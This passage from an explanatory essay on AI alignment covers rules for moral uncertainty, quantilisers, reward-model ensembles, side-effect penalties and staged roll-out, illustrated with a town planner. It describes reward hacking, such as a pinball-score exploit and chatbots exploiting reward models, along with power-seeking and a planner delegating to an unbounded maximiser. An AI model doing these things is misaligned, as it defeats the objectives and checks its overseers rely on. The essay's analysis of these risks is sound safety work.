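Suppose 20% of users want the wide shape, as the robot believes, and nobody is trying to signal. The ordinary robot always builds the tall shape, so it is right 80% of the time. The new robot is right for everyone who wants the wide shape, but for only half of those who want the tall one, because the other half happen to place the side block first. It is right only 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% of the time. Once everyone knows how to signal, the new robot is right every time.

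## Planning when moral theories disagree

To identify its goal, a robot helping one person build a shape only needs to work out which shape that person wants. But working out what every resident of a town wants would not be enough for a planner to decide how to spend the budget, because residents want incompatible things and someone has to decide how to weigh them. The planner might count every satisfied preference equally, or put the worst off first. Residents disagree about that too, and a more accurate record of their disagreement doesn't resolve it. Their choices also can't show whether getting what they want is what makes their lives go well, since desire theorists, hedonists and objective list theorists disagree about exactly that.

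Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that a system wouldn't find the right balance by itself, however many human judgements it learned from, because people's judgements can contradict each other even when each one seems obviously right.

### Four conditions that can't all hold

Eckersley's argument uses a theorem by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about ranking populations. Suppose a planner has to rank four possible worlds. On its welfare scale, 100 is an excellent life, and 1, 2 and 3 are lives barely worth living.

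| World | Who lives there |
|---|---|
| A | A million people at 100 |
| B | The same million at 101, plus a huge number of extra people at 1 |
| C | As many people as in B, all at 2 |
| D | As many people as in B, all at 3 |

B seems at least as good as A, because the original million people are better off and the extra people have lives worth living. If there are enough extra people, C seems at least as good as B, because C is perfectly equal and nearly everyone is better off. D is better than C, because everyone is better off in D. But most people think A is at least as good as D, because no number of barely worthwhile lives makes up for losing a million excellent ones. These four judgements imply that D is better than itself, so no ranking can satisfy them all.

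Human supervisors comparing two worlds at a time might well make all four judgements. A system that fits a single utility function to their answers must then contradict at least one of those judgements. Eckersley thinks similar conflicts already affect medical software that trades off the length and quality of different people's lives, and also cites impossibility results about fairness.

One way to resolve the conflict is to give up one of the conditions. Some philosophers accept that D is better than A, which Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Eckersley considers it irresponsible to build any such choice into a system while people disagree so much about it, and thinks the system should remain uncertain instead.

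### Two ways to represent the uncertainty

The planner could use a partial order, which leaves some pairs of worlds unranked. Eckersley proves that the planner must then leave at least two of the four comparisons open. If it ranked B at least as high as A, C at least as high as B, and D above C, it would also have to rank D above A, so it couldn't leave only that comparison open.

Alternatively, the planner could assign probabilities to complete rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the conditions' chances of being violated must add up to at least 100%, and at least one condition must have a chance of 25% or more. In a cycle of n conditions, at least one must have a chance of 1/n or more. That is substantial doubt when the cycle is short, but with 20 conditions the planner could be 95% confident in each.

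When a partial order leaves two options unranked, a planner might do nothing, ask a person, choose at random or look for another option that is clearly better. Probabilities allow finer rules. The planner could take the option most likely to be best if it leads by at least 20 percentage points, and otherwise ask a person. It would act on a split of 70 to 30 but ask about a split of 55 to 45.

Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents certain of an open-ended objective will almost always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives will do so only if those others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. The second conjecture seems doubtful. Money and computing power are useful for almost any objective, so an agent that didn't know which objective was right could still have a reason to take them from people.

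### Following the likeliest theory

A planner that is unsure which moral theory is right still needs a rule for choosing. Suppose the council is considering exercise classes and outings for isolated pensioners, and could make attendance compulsory or let people opt in. The planner divides its credence, or degree of belief, between a theory that pleasure matters most and a theory that autonomy does. Under each theory, each option has a choiceworthiness score, which measures how strong the reasons for choosing it are.

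| | Credence | Compulsory | Opt-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure theory | 0.6 | 100 | 60 |
| Autonomy theory | 0.4 | −100 | 50 |

The simplest rule, known as My Favourite Theory, is to do whatever the likeliest theory recommends. Here that means making the programme compulsory.

This rule depends on how the planner counts theories. Suppose it notices that its pleasure theory is two theories, one that measures pleasure by intensity and duration and another that also includes quality. If it gives each a credence of 0.3, the autonomy theory becomes the most likely, and the planner switches to the opt-in programme even though it has no new information about either option.

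The philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman tried to fix this by treating two theories as the same only if they would never disagree about what to do. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) reply with the case of Tracy, who is 98% sure that benefits to the worse off should get extra weight. She isn't sure how much extra, so she divides that 98% equally among 98 slightly different versions of the view, giving each 1%. The other 2% goes to utilitarianism, which makes it her favourite theory, so she must follow it even when all 98 others oppose it.

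A planner can avoid this problem by choosing the option most likely to be right, whichever theories support it. But that rule, like My Favourite Theory, ignores how much is at stake. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Rebecca, who is evenly split between hedonism and a theory that values self-realisation. She can choose a decadent life, a secluded life of study, or a middle path that gives up only a cocktail on the beach from the first and a morning of contemplation from the second. The middle path seems sensible, but neither rule would pick it, because neither theory ranks it first.

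### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill and colleagues would instead multiply each score by the credence in its theory and add up the results. For the pensioners' programme, this gives:

- compulsory: 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−100) = 20
- opt-in: 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 50 = 56

The opt-in programme wins because it is fairly good on both theories, while compulsion is terrible on one of them.

The main argument is that people should treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. Suppose Sophie is wondering whether to eat chicken. She thinks it would be wrong if chickens were persons, but she isn't sure whether they are. She also doesn't know whether her doubt is about what chickens experience, which is a factual question, or about which experiences make something a person, which is a moral one. It would be strange if she had to find out which kind of doubt she had before she could decide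 whether to eat the chicken.

People can reasonably assign probabilities to moral claims even if, as some object, moral truths couldn't have been otherwise, unlike the weather. The thousandth digit of pi couldn't have been otherwise either, but someone who hasn't worked it out can reasonably pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the digit is 7.

### Putting theories on the same scale

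Dividing the autonomy scores by ten gives compulsion −10 and the opt-in programme 5. The expected scores become 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−10) = 56 for compulsion and 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 5 = 38 for the opt-in programme, so compulsion scores higher.

The new scores rank the options in the same order and represent the autonomy theory just as well as the old ones did, much as Fahrenheit and Celsius represent the same temperatures. The result depends on how many units of pleasure a unit of autonomy is worth, and neither theory supplies that exchange rate. In this example, the planner chooses the opt-in programme if it multiplies the original autonomy scores by more than 0.4, and compulsion if it multiplies them by less.

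Even closely related theories can be hard to compare. The philosopher Brian Hedden considers a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. Total utilitarians would support it because total happiness would double, but average utilitarians would oppose it. If a unit of happiness counts the same in a total as in an average, anyone maximising expected choiceworthiness must support the policy unless they think the average view is at least 12 billion times as likely as the total view.

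MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that some theories may be impossible to compare, but argue that others clearly can be compared. Two utilitarians might agree about everything that affects only humans and disagree only about whether animals matter. It is natural to assume that saving a human life is equally important on both views, and this puts them on a common scale. The pleasure and autonomy theories agree on less. Both might support the debt-advice office, one because debtors would worry less and the other because they would have more control over their lives, but that is no reason to think the office is equally important on both theories.

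For theories without a common scale, MacAskill and colleagues recommend adjusting the scores so that every theory's scores have the same variance. If the planner does this using only the two versions of the pensioners' programme, the preferred option on each theory gets +1 and the other gets −1. Compulsion then scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and the opt-in programme scores −0.2. Dividing the autonomy scores by ten no longer changes the result, but the size of the stakes no longer affects it either, so the planner is back to following the most likely theory. Adjusting the scores over a wider range of options would preserve some information about stakes, but someone would have to choose the range.

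### Fanaticism

Under expected choiceworthiness, a theory that the planner considers almost certainly false can also control its decisions if the theory's scores are large enough. Philosophers call this fanaticism. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. The right-hand room contains a collapsed person. Four people live in the left-hand room, and there is a 50% chance that they are still inside.

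| | Credence | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.99 | −1 | −2 |
| Duty to save anyone in immediate danger | 0.01 | −10,000 | −1,000 |

Utilitarianism favours the left room, where the robot would save two people on average. But the expected scores are −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so a theory in which the robot has 1% credence leads it to go right.

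The problem is worse if a theory treats some act, such as lying, as infinitely wrong. Any nonzero credence in that theory then outweighs every finite consideration. If a planner also gave some credence to a theory on which lying was infinitely right, its expected score for lying would be undefined.

MacAskill and colleagues answer that ordinary decisions face the same problem, since a tiny chance of an infinitely good heaven would dominate them too, and nobody has a fully satisfactory solution. They also suggest that theories with absolute prohibitions might only rank options, without measuring how much worse one is than another. The planner could then convert those rankings into limited scores. These replies make the rule no worse than standard decision theory, but it still isn't safe to give to a machine, because anyone who could persuade the town planner to take an extreme theory slightly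 seriously could control its budget.

Szabo and colleagues propose using the median instead of the average. The planner sorts an option's scores from lowest to highest, weights each by the credence in its theory, and takes the one in the middle. The robot would then go left, because the utilitarian score is the middle one for both rooms. Szabo and colleagues prove that this rule is never fanatical by their definition, whereas expected choiceworthiness is as fanatical as a rule can be. But whenever one theory has more than half the credence, its score is the median for every option. The pensioners' programme would therefore be compulsory even if making it so scored minus a million under the autonomy theory.

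### A parliament of theories

Another approach is to imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the planner's credence in it. Bostrom (2009) sketched this idea as a metaphor, and *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops it into a procedure. The delegates bargain and then vote, believing that the winner will be chosen by a lottery in which each option's chance equals its share of the votes. Even a large majority therefore has a reason to make deals with a minority.

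For the pensioners' programme, there would be 60 pleasure delegates and 40 autonomy delegates. If they didn't reach a deal, a lottery would give compulsion a 60% chance of winning. The lottery would be worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 60 = 84 to the pleasure delegates and 0.6 × (−100) + 0.4 × 50 = −40 to the autonomy delegates. Suppose someone proposed automatic enrolment with an opt-out, which scores 90 on the pleasure theory and 20 on the autonomy theory. Both groups would prefer this to the lottery, so they would vote for it.

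Dividing the autonomy scores by ten wouldn't affect the deal, because each delegate compares the options using only their own theory. Maximising expected choiceworthiness would also lead to automatic enrolment on the original scale, with a score of 62, but to compulsion on the reduced scale, by 56 to 54.8. The parliament also resists fanaticism, because a theory can't gain extra delegates by having enormous scores.

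The compromise depends on the delegates wrongly believing that a lottery will decide the outcome. Newberry and Ord instead have the option with the most votes win, to avoid the lottery picking a very unpopular option. If the delegates knew this, the 60 pleasure delegates could vote for compulsion. The compromise also depends on someone proposing automatic enrolment. With only the original two options, the pleasure delegates would reject the opt-in programme, since 60 is less than 84, and compulsion would win.

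A more serious weakness is that the parliament can choose inconsistently over time. Suppose three theories have equal credence and rank three options as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two-thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. A planner that voted on one pair at a time could cycle among the options without settling on one, and might make a series of decisions that every theory ranks below another series available to the planner. Considering every future decision at once would prevent this, but no one could do the calculation. Newberry and Ord think some inconsistency is almost unavoidable for any rule that avoids fanaticism.

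### Learning agents and language models

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) trained agents that used rules of this kind. The agents faced trolley problems in small grid worlds, where a runaway trolley was about to hit several people and the agent could divert it to hit one person instead. Under the utilitarian theory, all harm counted equally, while under the other theory, only harm that the agent caused counted.

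In one method, called Nash voting, a separate learner represented each theory. Each learner had the same budget of votes, which the system weighted by the credence in that learner's theory. In a single trolley problem, the theory with more credence always won, however many people were on the track, because both learners cast all their votes for their preferred option. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row without knowing how many people the second would endanger, the learners sometimes saved votes for the second, which allowed the number of people at risk to affect the decisions.

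A second experiment added a compromise option. The agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, do nothing, or compromise by diverting the trolley towards two people. Pushing the man was best on the utilitarian theory and worst on the other theory, and doing nothing was the reverse. Apart from a few minor artefacts, the agent never diverted the trolley under Nash voting. It often did under variance voting, which gives each theory's scores the same spread and then adds them up weighted by credence, when the credences were close. Giving an agent several theories therefore doesn't guarantee compromise, because the result depends heavily on the voting procedure.

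Variance voting had a different fault. When Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" option that would harm a great many people and was the worst option on both theories, the agent often switched from diverting the trolley to doing nothing.

The same thing could happen to the council. With only two options, variance voting makes the pensioners' programme compulsory. Suppose the council also considers a curfew for pensioners, which scores −500 on the pleasure theory and −150 on the autonomy theory. The curfew spreads out the pleasure scores so much that the gap between compulsory and opt-in attendance shrinks from 2 standard deviations to about 0.15, while the gap on the autonomy theory shrinks only from 2 to about 1.8. The opt-in programme now wins, because 0.4 × 1.8 is far more than 0.6 × 0.15. Someone who wanted the opt-in programme could therefore get it by proposing a curfew that nobody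 supported.

These experiments are good evidence of how the rules behave, but much weaker evidence that an agent could apply the rules in a real town, because Ecoffet and Lehman wrote the scores by hand and the agent never had to recognise harm for itself.

Other researchers have tried to combine moral views in language models. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) draws on expected choiceworthiness to combine models that follow different ethical theories. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) pools the moral judgements of several language models into a consensus, then adjusts the models that consistently disagree with it. This seems risky because models trained on similar text may share the same mistakes, and adjusting the outliers removes disagreement that might have revealed those mistakes.

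*MET* (2026) includes a prompt that has a language model choose how to handle moral uncertainty in a given situation. The model can, for example, commit to the most defensible theory, maximise expected value, or choose the option with the least harmful outcome. On the original scores for the pensioners' programme, the first method would favour compulsion and the other two would favour opting in. A model that chooses the method therefore makes much of the moral decision.

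### Where the credences come from

All three main rules need credences, and a figure as exact as 0.6 is hard to justify. Many people would say only that they lean towards one theory. MacAskill and colleagues don't assume that people have exact credences. They accept that a planner with imprecise credences would have to modify expected choiceworthiness, and they would use whatever modification is right for imprecise beliefs about facts.

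An imprecise credence is sometimes enough to settle the choice. On the original scores, the opt-in programme wins as long as the credence in the pleasure theory is below about 79%. A council that could only place its credence between 50% and 70% would have a clear answer, but one with a range of 50% to 90% would not. When the autonomy scores are ten times smaller, however, compulsion wins at any credence above about 27%. In this example, uncertainty about the scale is a much bigger problem than uncertainty about the credences.

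Designers could get exact weights by surveying residents about which theory they support, but 60% support for the pleasure theory doesn't establish a 60% chance that it is true. The weight is better understood as a share of influence. Dividing influence by popular support may be a fair way to run a town, but it needs a political justification.

Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that the weights should also depend on the situation. In their example, a robot in a burning hospital in a country under blockade can save either an unconscious patient or a supply of insulin. Utilitarianism favours the insulin if the blockade will last, but the robot's forecast is unreliable, so Szabo and Modgil would reduce the weight of utilitarianism when scoring the insulin option.

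If a theory's weight varies between options, the combined scores can reverse a ranking that every theory shares. Suppose one theory scores the park at 10 and the market at 9, and another scores them at 2 and 1. Both favour the park. But if the first theory has a weight of 0.1 for the park, where forecasts are poor, and 0.9 for the market, and the second theory has the remaining weight, then the park gets 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 and the market gets 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2. Szabo and Modgil regard this as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined, and don't think it is necessarily a fault. It would be simpler to correct the forecast, because doubt about whether a blockade will last is doubt about a fact and no reason to trust utilitarianism less.

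In Kolker and colleagues' method, people with a stake in the system rank the moral theories, with ties allowed, instead of assigning them credences. For each possible outcome of an action, the planner then checks whether the action led to a moral violation that another action would have been less likely to cause. It chooses the action with the lowest chance of this kind of regret.

They apply the method to Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. If he waits two hours for his next delivery, he has an 84% chance of dying. If he steals Carla's insulin, the average number of deaths falls to 0.5, but Carla might die. A utilitarian would steal it, and a strict rule against theft would forbid it. Ranking the theories avoids having to decide how many thefts a life is worth. But if the rule against theft ranks strictly first, Hal can't steal the insulin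 however many lives it would save.

### When values are too vague for probabilities

In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) object to representing moral disagreement as uncertainty at all. They compare such disagreement to the puzzle of how many grains of sand make a heap. Philosophers called epistemicists believe there is an exact number, although nobody knows it. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz see the same assumption in MacAskill's work on moral uncertainty and in Stuart Russell's plan for machines to learn human preferences. On their reading, both assume that the right answer already exists and that more information could reveal it.

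Dobbe and colleagues think that some questions about values have no answer until the people affected agree on a standard. Whether a programme for pensioners respects their autonomy may be one of them, since "autonomy" could mean never having to attend anything, or being fit enough to go out alone. If no fact settles which meaning is right, a credence of 0.4 in one of them isn't the probability of anything. Dobbe and colleagues also borrow the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea that two options can be on a par, meaning that they are comparable in importance but neither is better and they aren't equal. They regard such a choice as political when different people have a stake in it, and want developers to give those people ways to deliberate and dissent throughout a system's design and use.

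The criticism of MacAskill is only partly fair. MacAskill and colleagues do consider theories on which some options are incomparable, and suggest calling one option better only if it ranks higher under every reasonable way of filling in the missing comparisons. But the objection is right that a calculation leaves out what might change when residents discuss the programme. They might change their minds about what autonomy requires, or think of automatic enrolment when the planner hadn't. Dobbe and colleagues define dissent as feedback outside the range of previous inputs, which is the kind a planner trained on old surveys would be least able to interpret.

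Deliberation has its own problems. Isolated pensioners are among the people least likely to come to a public meeting. If the meeting ends without agreement, the council still needs a way to decide. Majority votes among residents can cycle, as they can in the moral parliament.

The planner could at least help the council work out which decisions need this much discussion. If the debt-advice office comes out ahead on every theory and every plausible scale, the council would gain little from a long debate about autonomy before funding it. The pensioners' programme needs more discussion because the answer depends on an exchange rate that nobody can justify. But a vote of the whole town would be a poor way to settle it, since most voters would never have to attend the programme.

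## Limiting how far a planner optimises

Residents may discuss the budget all winter and still leave the council with an objective everyone knows is flawed. The council can then keep the objective but change how the planner uses it, so that the planner no longer chooses a budget by score alone.

Suppose the council can afford one of four programmes. The planner has data on how often similar towns have chosen each one. It also scores each programme on three plausible objectives: the survey score alone, the survey score plus friendships at the market, and the survey score with extra weight for the worst-off residents. A score of zero means no change.

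| Programme | Share of past budgets | Survey score | With friendships | With extra weight for the worst off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park on the market site | 0.1% | 12 | −3 | 9 |
| Later bus | 49.9% | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Debt-advice office | 30% | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Visits to pensioners | 20% | 3 | 5 | 4 |

A planner that simply maximises the survey score builds the park.

### Quantilisers

A quantiliser picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of ordinary plans. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea. The designers choose a trusted distribution, such as the plans people usually adopt, weighted by how likely people are to adopt them. The quantiliser ranks these plans by the objective and draws one from the top fraction q. If q is 1, it imitates people, and as q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser.

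Its safety rests on a short proof. Write D(a) for the probability of plan a under the trusted distribution. The quantiliser discards every plan below the cut-off and scales up the rest until their probabilities add up to 1. Since the rest had a total probability of q, each one's probability rises to D(a)/q. (A plan that straddles the cut-off gets less.) No plan therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If Q(a) is the quantiliser's probability of choosing plan a, and h(a) is the harm that plan would do, which is never negative, then

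expected harm = sum of Q(a) × h(a) ≤ sum of (D(a)/q) × h(a) = (1/q) × expected harm under the trusted distribution.

Suppose one ordinary plan in a million is a disaster. With q at 1%, the chance of disaster is at most 100 in a million, even if the disastrous plans get the highest scores. The designers don't have to know which plans are disastrous or what would go wrong. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same limit on harm gets a higher expected score.

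Cross and colleagues suggest using quantilisers. In their railway example with 20 switches, a 1% quantiliser that weighted the million or so states equally would cause the crash about once in ten thousand times. With only two switches, the crash is one of four states, so it fills the whole top 1% and the quantiliser causes it every time.

In the town, a 10% quantiliser would have a 1% chance (0.1% / 10%) of building the park, and would otherwise run the later bus. A 1% quantiliser would have a 10% chance of building the park.

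### When the guarantee fails

The bound is useless if harm is common. If 2% of past budgets wrecked a neighbourhood, the limit on the probability that a 1% quantiliser picks such a budget is 200%, and no probability can exceed 100% anyway.

*Embedded Agency* also raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. Past budgets are a reasonable source for buses and debt advice, but a task nobody has done before has no ordinary plans to draw on. Designers could train a model to imitate councillors, but if its rare mistakes scored well, the quantiliser would select them. Drawing equally from every possible plan would not solve this either. Alexander Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), classes a quantiliser that does this as "retargetable", a property the thesis links to seeking power under most objectives.

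Benefits that the objective overlooks can also hide harms. Suppose 1% of past budgets did 100 units of damage that the survey missed, and another 1% brought 100 units of benefit that it also missed. These effects cancel out across past budgets, but if the damaging ones have the highest scores, a 1% quantiliser chooses only those. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that quantilising gives the best guarantee when there is a limit on how much good the objective can overlook. If there is no limit on overlooked good or overlooked harm, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

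Repeated choices also weaken the bound. Ten years of weekly decisions, each with a one-in-ten-thousand risk, add up to about a 5% chance of disaster. The bound weakens further when a disaster takes several steps. If the planner quantilises each of three decisions at 1%, a particular series of three can become a million times as likely (100 × 100 × 100), so a one-in-a-million series could become certain. Drawing a whole year's plan at once would restore the original bound for that year, but few councils have enough past years to supply a trusted distribution of whole-year plans.

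A quantiliser might hand its job to a maximiser, since that would be an effective way to get a high score. MIRI answers that the trusted distribution could make such delegation very unlikely. This answer gets weaker as people delegate more of their ordinary work to AI.

Carey tested quantilisers on three simple control and video-game tasks with misleading scores. In a pinball game, players can run up points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. The maximisers exploited the scores in all three tasks, and the quantilisers outperformed them on the true measure. But the quantilisers did somewhat worse than plain imitation in two tasks, including pinball, the only task with a theoretical guarantee. They learned from only a few hundred or a few thousand recorded attempts, so they could only approximate the distribution in the proof.

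### Scoring plans by their worst case

A planner with several plausible objectives can give each programme the lowest score that any of them assigns. The debt-advice office then ranks first with 4, followed by the visits with 3, the bus with 1 and the park with −3. Averaging the scores would be much less cautious. The park would rank first with 6, ahead of the bus and the debt-advice office with 5 each, so the planner would still demolish the market.

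As with inverse reward design, a long enough list of objectives would make this planner reject everything. *Quantile Maximization* describes a family of rules that rank each option by a chosen quantile of its possible outcomes, from the worst case to the best. If the planner had 20 equally likely objectives and ranked programmes by their second-lowest score, it could fund one that was a disaster on a single objective, but it would be ignoring a 5% chance of disaster.

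Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, connect averaging and worst-case scoring with one formula. They imagine an adversary who shifts probability towards a plan's low scores, but pays a penalty, with weight β, for departing from the planner's beliefs. The plan's score becomes

−β × log(average of e^(−score/β)).

When β is very large, this is the plain average, and as β approaches zero, it approaches the worst case. If the possible scores follow a bell curve, it equals the average minus the variance divided by 2β. The variance is 42 for the park and 2 for the debt office. With β at 10, the park gets 6 − 42/20 = 3.9 and the debt office gets 5 − 2/20 = 4.9, so the debt office scores higher. This formula can be badly wrong here because three scores don't follow a bell curve. With β at 1, it gives the park 6 − 42/2 = −15, far below the lowest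 score any objective assigns.

### Ensembles of reward models

Developers apply the same idea to chatbots by training several reward models and combining their scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) points out that averaging the scores still lets a chatbot exploit one reward model that is badly wrong. Taking the lowest score prevents this as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the reply.

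Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, investigated how different the members of an ensemble need to be. They trained five base models that differed only in a random seed, which set their starting parameters and sample of training text, and made five reward models from each. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary replies, but when two with different base models scored the same 16 replies, their top-scoring replies differed more than half the time.

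This variety improved results on a summarising task. A larger reward model rated summaries picked by a single reward model above ordinary ones 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for summaries picked by an ensemble with one shared base model and 90% for an ensemble with five different base models. Averaging the ensemble's scores was usually the best or nearly the best way to combine them, while taking the lowest score generally did worse than other methods.

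The ensembles didn't fix errors that all their members shared. About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data were lists, but after training against an ensemble, the chatbot wrote lists about half the time. Models trained to write good summaries made them twice as long and copied more from the source. Models trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because that left less to get wrong. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) makes the general point that ensembles cancel independent errors but not shared ones, which are likely when all the members come from one base model.

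Recent work measures how much this matters. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, consider J judges whose errors are equally large and have an average correlation of ρ. Such a panel is worth

J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. In their tests, four real judges were worth about 1.5, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8.

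They also prove that nobody can detect a shared error from the judges' scores alone. If every judge overrates a reply by 2 points, the scores are the same as if the reply were 2 points better. The judges agree, so a penalty for disagreement has no effect. Finding the error requires outside evidence, such as an answer key. Afrin and Shihab used one to check a small, weak model on 120 school maths problems, with 32 candidate answers to each. Choosing the answer with the highest average score from five judges gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than using single judges, although about 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the candidates. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores clearly beat the plain average.

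All three of the town planner's objectives include the survey score, so if the survey leaves out people in care homes, the worst case leaves them out too.

### Avoiding the unfamiliar

A planner can also penalise options that differ from the cases where its objective is reliable. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict a reward model's internal activity on typical answers. The network predicts badly when an answer is unusual, and the size of its error is used as a penalty. On school maths problems, accuracy with the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers to choose from. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% with 512 answers.

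The reward model did worse on a set of hard reasoning problems of a different kind. Choosing from 512 answers, the reward model alone got 1.7% right, and adding the penalty raised this to 11%. But the penalty alone, which picks the most typical answer, got 22.1%, so ignoring the objective worked better here than limiting how far it was optimised.

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) make an agent averse to novelty through its beliefs. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that a huge loss is also possible. Once it has learned that familiar actions earn high rewards, it has little to gain from anything new. Suppose a familiar programme reliably earns 0.9 and a new one would earn 1, but might instead earn −1,000. The new one is worth trying only if the chance of the loss is below about one in ten thousand. With one precedent in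 a thousand budgets, the town planner could hardly be that sure about the park, so it would probably stick with the bus.

When this agent's expected reward falls too low, it hands control to a trusted mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor almost all the time, and that it doesn't cause any kind of event that can be described simply before a mentor has done so. The proofs concern an ideal agent that no computer could run exactly, and the safety result depends on how safely the mentors act.

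Caution at one stage of training can also backfire at the next. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative training on fixed data made reasoning models exploit their reward models more when they later learned from new attempts.

### Side effects and lost options

Designers can penalise a planner for side effects, but they can't list every side effect in advance. Turner's attainable utility preservation avoids the need for a list by measuring how a plan changes what the planner could achieve later. The designers choose some auxiliary goals, and the planner compares how well it could pursue each one after carrying out the plan and after doing nothing:

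score = objective − λ × average change in what it could achieve,

where λ is the weight of the penalty, and gains and losses both count as changes.

Suppose the auxiliary goals are to hold a market, build homes and stage outdoor events, each rated from 0 to 10. Demolition would cut the market rating from 9 to 0 and the homes rating from 5 to 2, but raise the events rating from 2 to 8. The changes average (9 + 3 + 6) / 3 = 6 in size, so with λ at 1, the park's score falls from 12 to 6. If the bus lowers each rating by 1 because it ties up money, its score falls from 8 to 7, which is higher than the park's.

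The penalty covers gains as well as losses because a planner that can suddenly achieve much more may have acquired power that it could misuse. If only losses counted, the park would get 12 − 4 = 8 and win instead.

The comparison with doing nothing can also discourage rescues. If the market's roof is going to collapse this winter, repairing it saves a market that would be lost if the planner did nothing. The planner is penalised for that change, much as it would be for demolishing the market.

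### Staged roll-out

Staged roll-out is the institutional version of a penalty for lost options. If the planner chose the park, the council could turf over one row of stalls for a month, then half the market for a summer, and demolish the building only after that. Reviewers with no stake in the planner's success would check the results after each stage and could stop the project.

*Admissibility Alignment* (Duffey, 2026) proposes similar checks in software. The system simulates each policy many times and rejects any that breaks a rule too often or whose worst outcomes are too bad on average. It compares expected value only among the policies that pass, and it can refer risky decisions to people. Suppose the council allows at most a 5% chance of bankrupting traders, and the simulations give the park a 30% chance. The system then rejects the park, and the bus wins on the survey score. Simulations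 are quicker than pilots and put no real traders at risk, but they can reveal only problems that someone has modelled.

Pilots can miss rare or slow harms. If a programme seriously harms one person in 1,000, a pilot with 50 people has about a 5% chance of including such a case, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 3,000 people. Slow harms are even harder to detect, because a flawed objective can improve people's lives for a while before it fails, and early reviews may be entirely positive.

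### The costs of caution

If the survey score is right, the bus is 4 units worse than the park and the debt office is 8 units worse. If the values of plans follow a bell curve, the top 1% average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 plans is about 3.9 above. A 1% quantiliser with a perfect objective would therefore give up roughly 30% of the possible gain. Marklund and colleagues proved that an agent with a well-chosen limit can do better than a harmless default, but they did not show how to find that limit.

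These methods also favour the status quo. A quantiliser that draws on past budgets will neglect whichever estate past councils neglected. Scoring inaction as zero makes it look safe, even while debtors stay at 2 out of 10. This bias has some merit, because a large change picked at random would probably make the town worse after people have spent generations adjusting it to suit themselves, although those with influence did most of the adjusting.

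Competition may be the hardest problem. Suppose two companies offer the council a planner, and only one limits how far its planner optimises. The unlimited planner's plans will have larger predicted gains, partly because the plans are better and partly because their benefits are more overestimated. A council that compares predictions will buy it. Comparing results from other towns would be wiser, but if the unlimited planner does well in most years and very rarely causes a disaster, it may have the better record until the disaster happens. Limits would therefore work better as a rule for every supplier than as one council's preference.

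### When delay is cheap

Defenders of caution can reply that waiting usually loses a little, whereas an irreversible mistake keeps doing damage. Suppose the council is planning for the next 30 years. A good park would make residents 1 unit better off each year, a bad one would make them 1 unit worse off, and there is an 80% chance that the park would be good. Waiting a year gives up 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 units on average. If a trial during that year would expose a bad park with probability r, it avoids an average loss of 0.2 × r × 29 = 5.8r units. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if r is above about 10%.

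That calculation depends on learning something during the delay. A council that spends the year commissioning another report on the same survey data postpones the park without learning anything new.

Waiting can also do irreversible harm. Debtors who lose their homes this winter won't get them back when the review ends, and a pensioner of 88 may not live another year. The council can close the debt-advice office next year if it doesn't help, so delaying its opening risks permanent losses to avoid a temporary one. The council should compare the irreversible effects of acting with those of waiting. It would then open the debt-advice office now, leave the market standing, and repair the roof now if it were failing.

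## The dispute over letting a wiser AI decide for humanity

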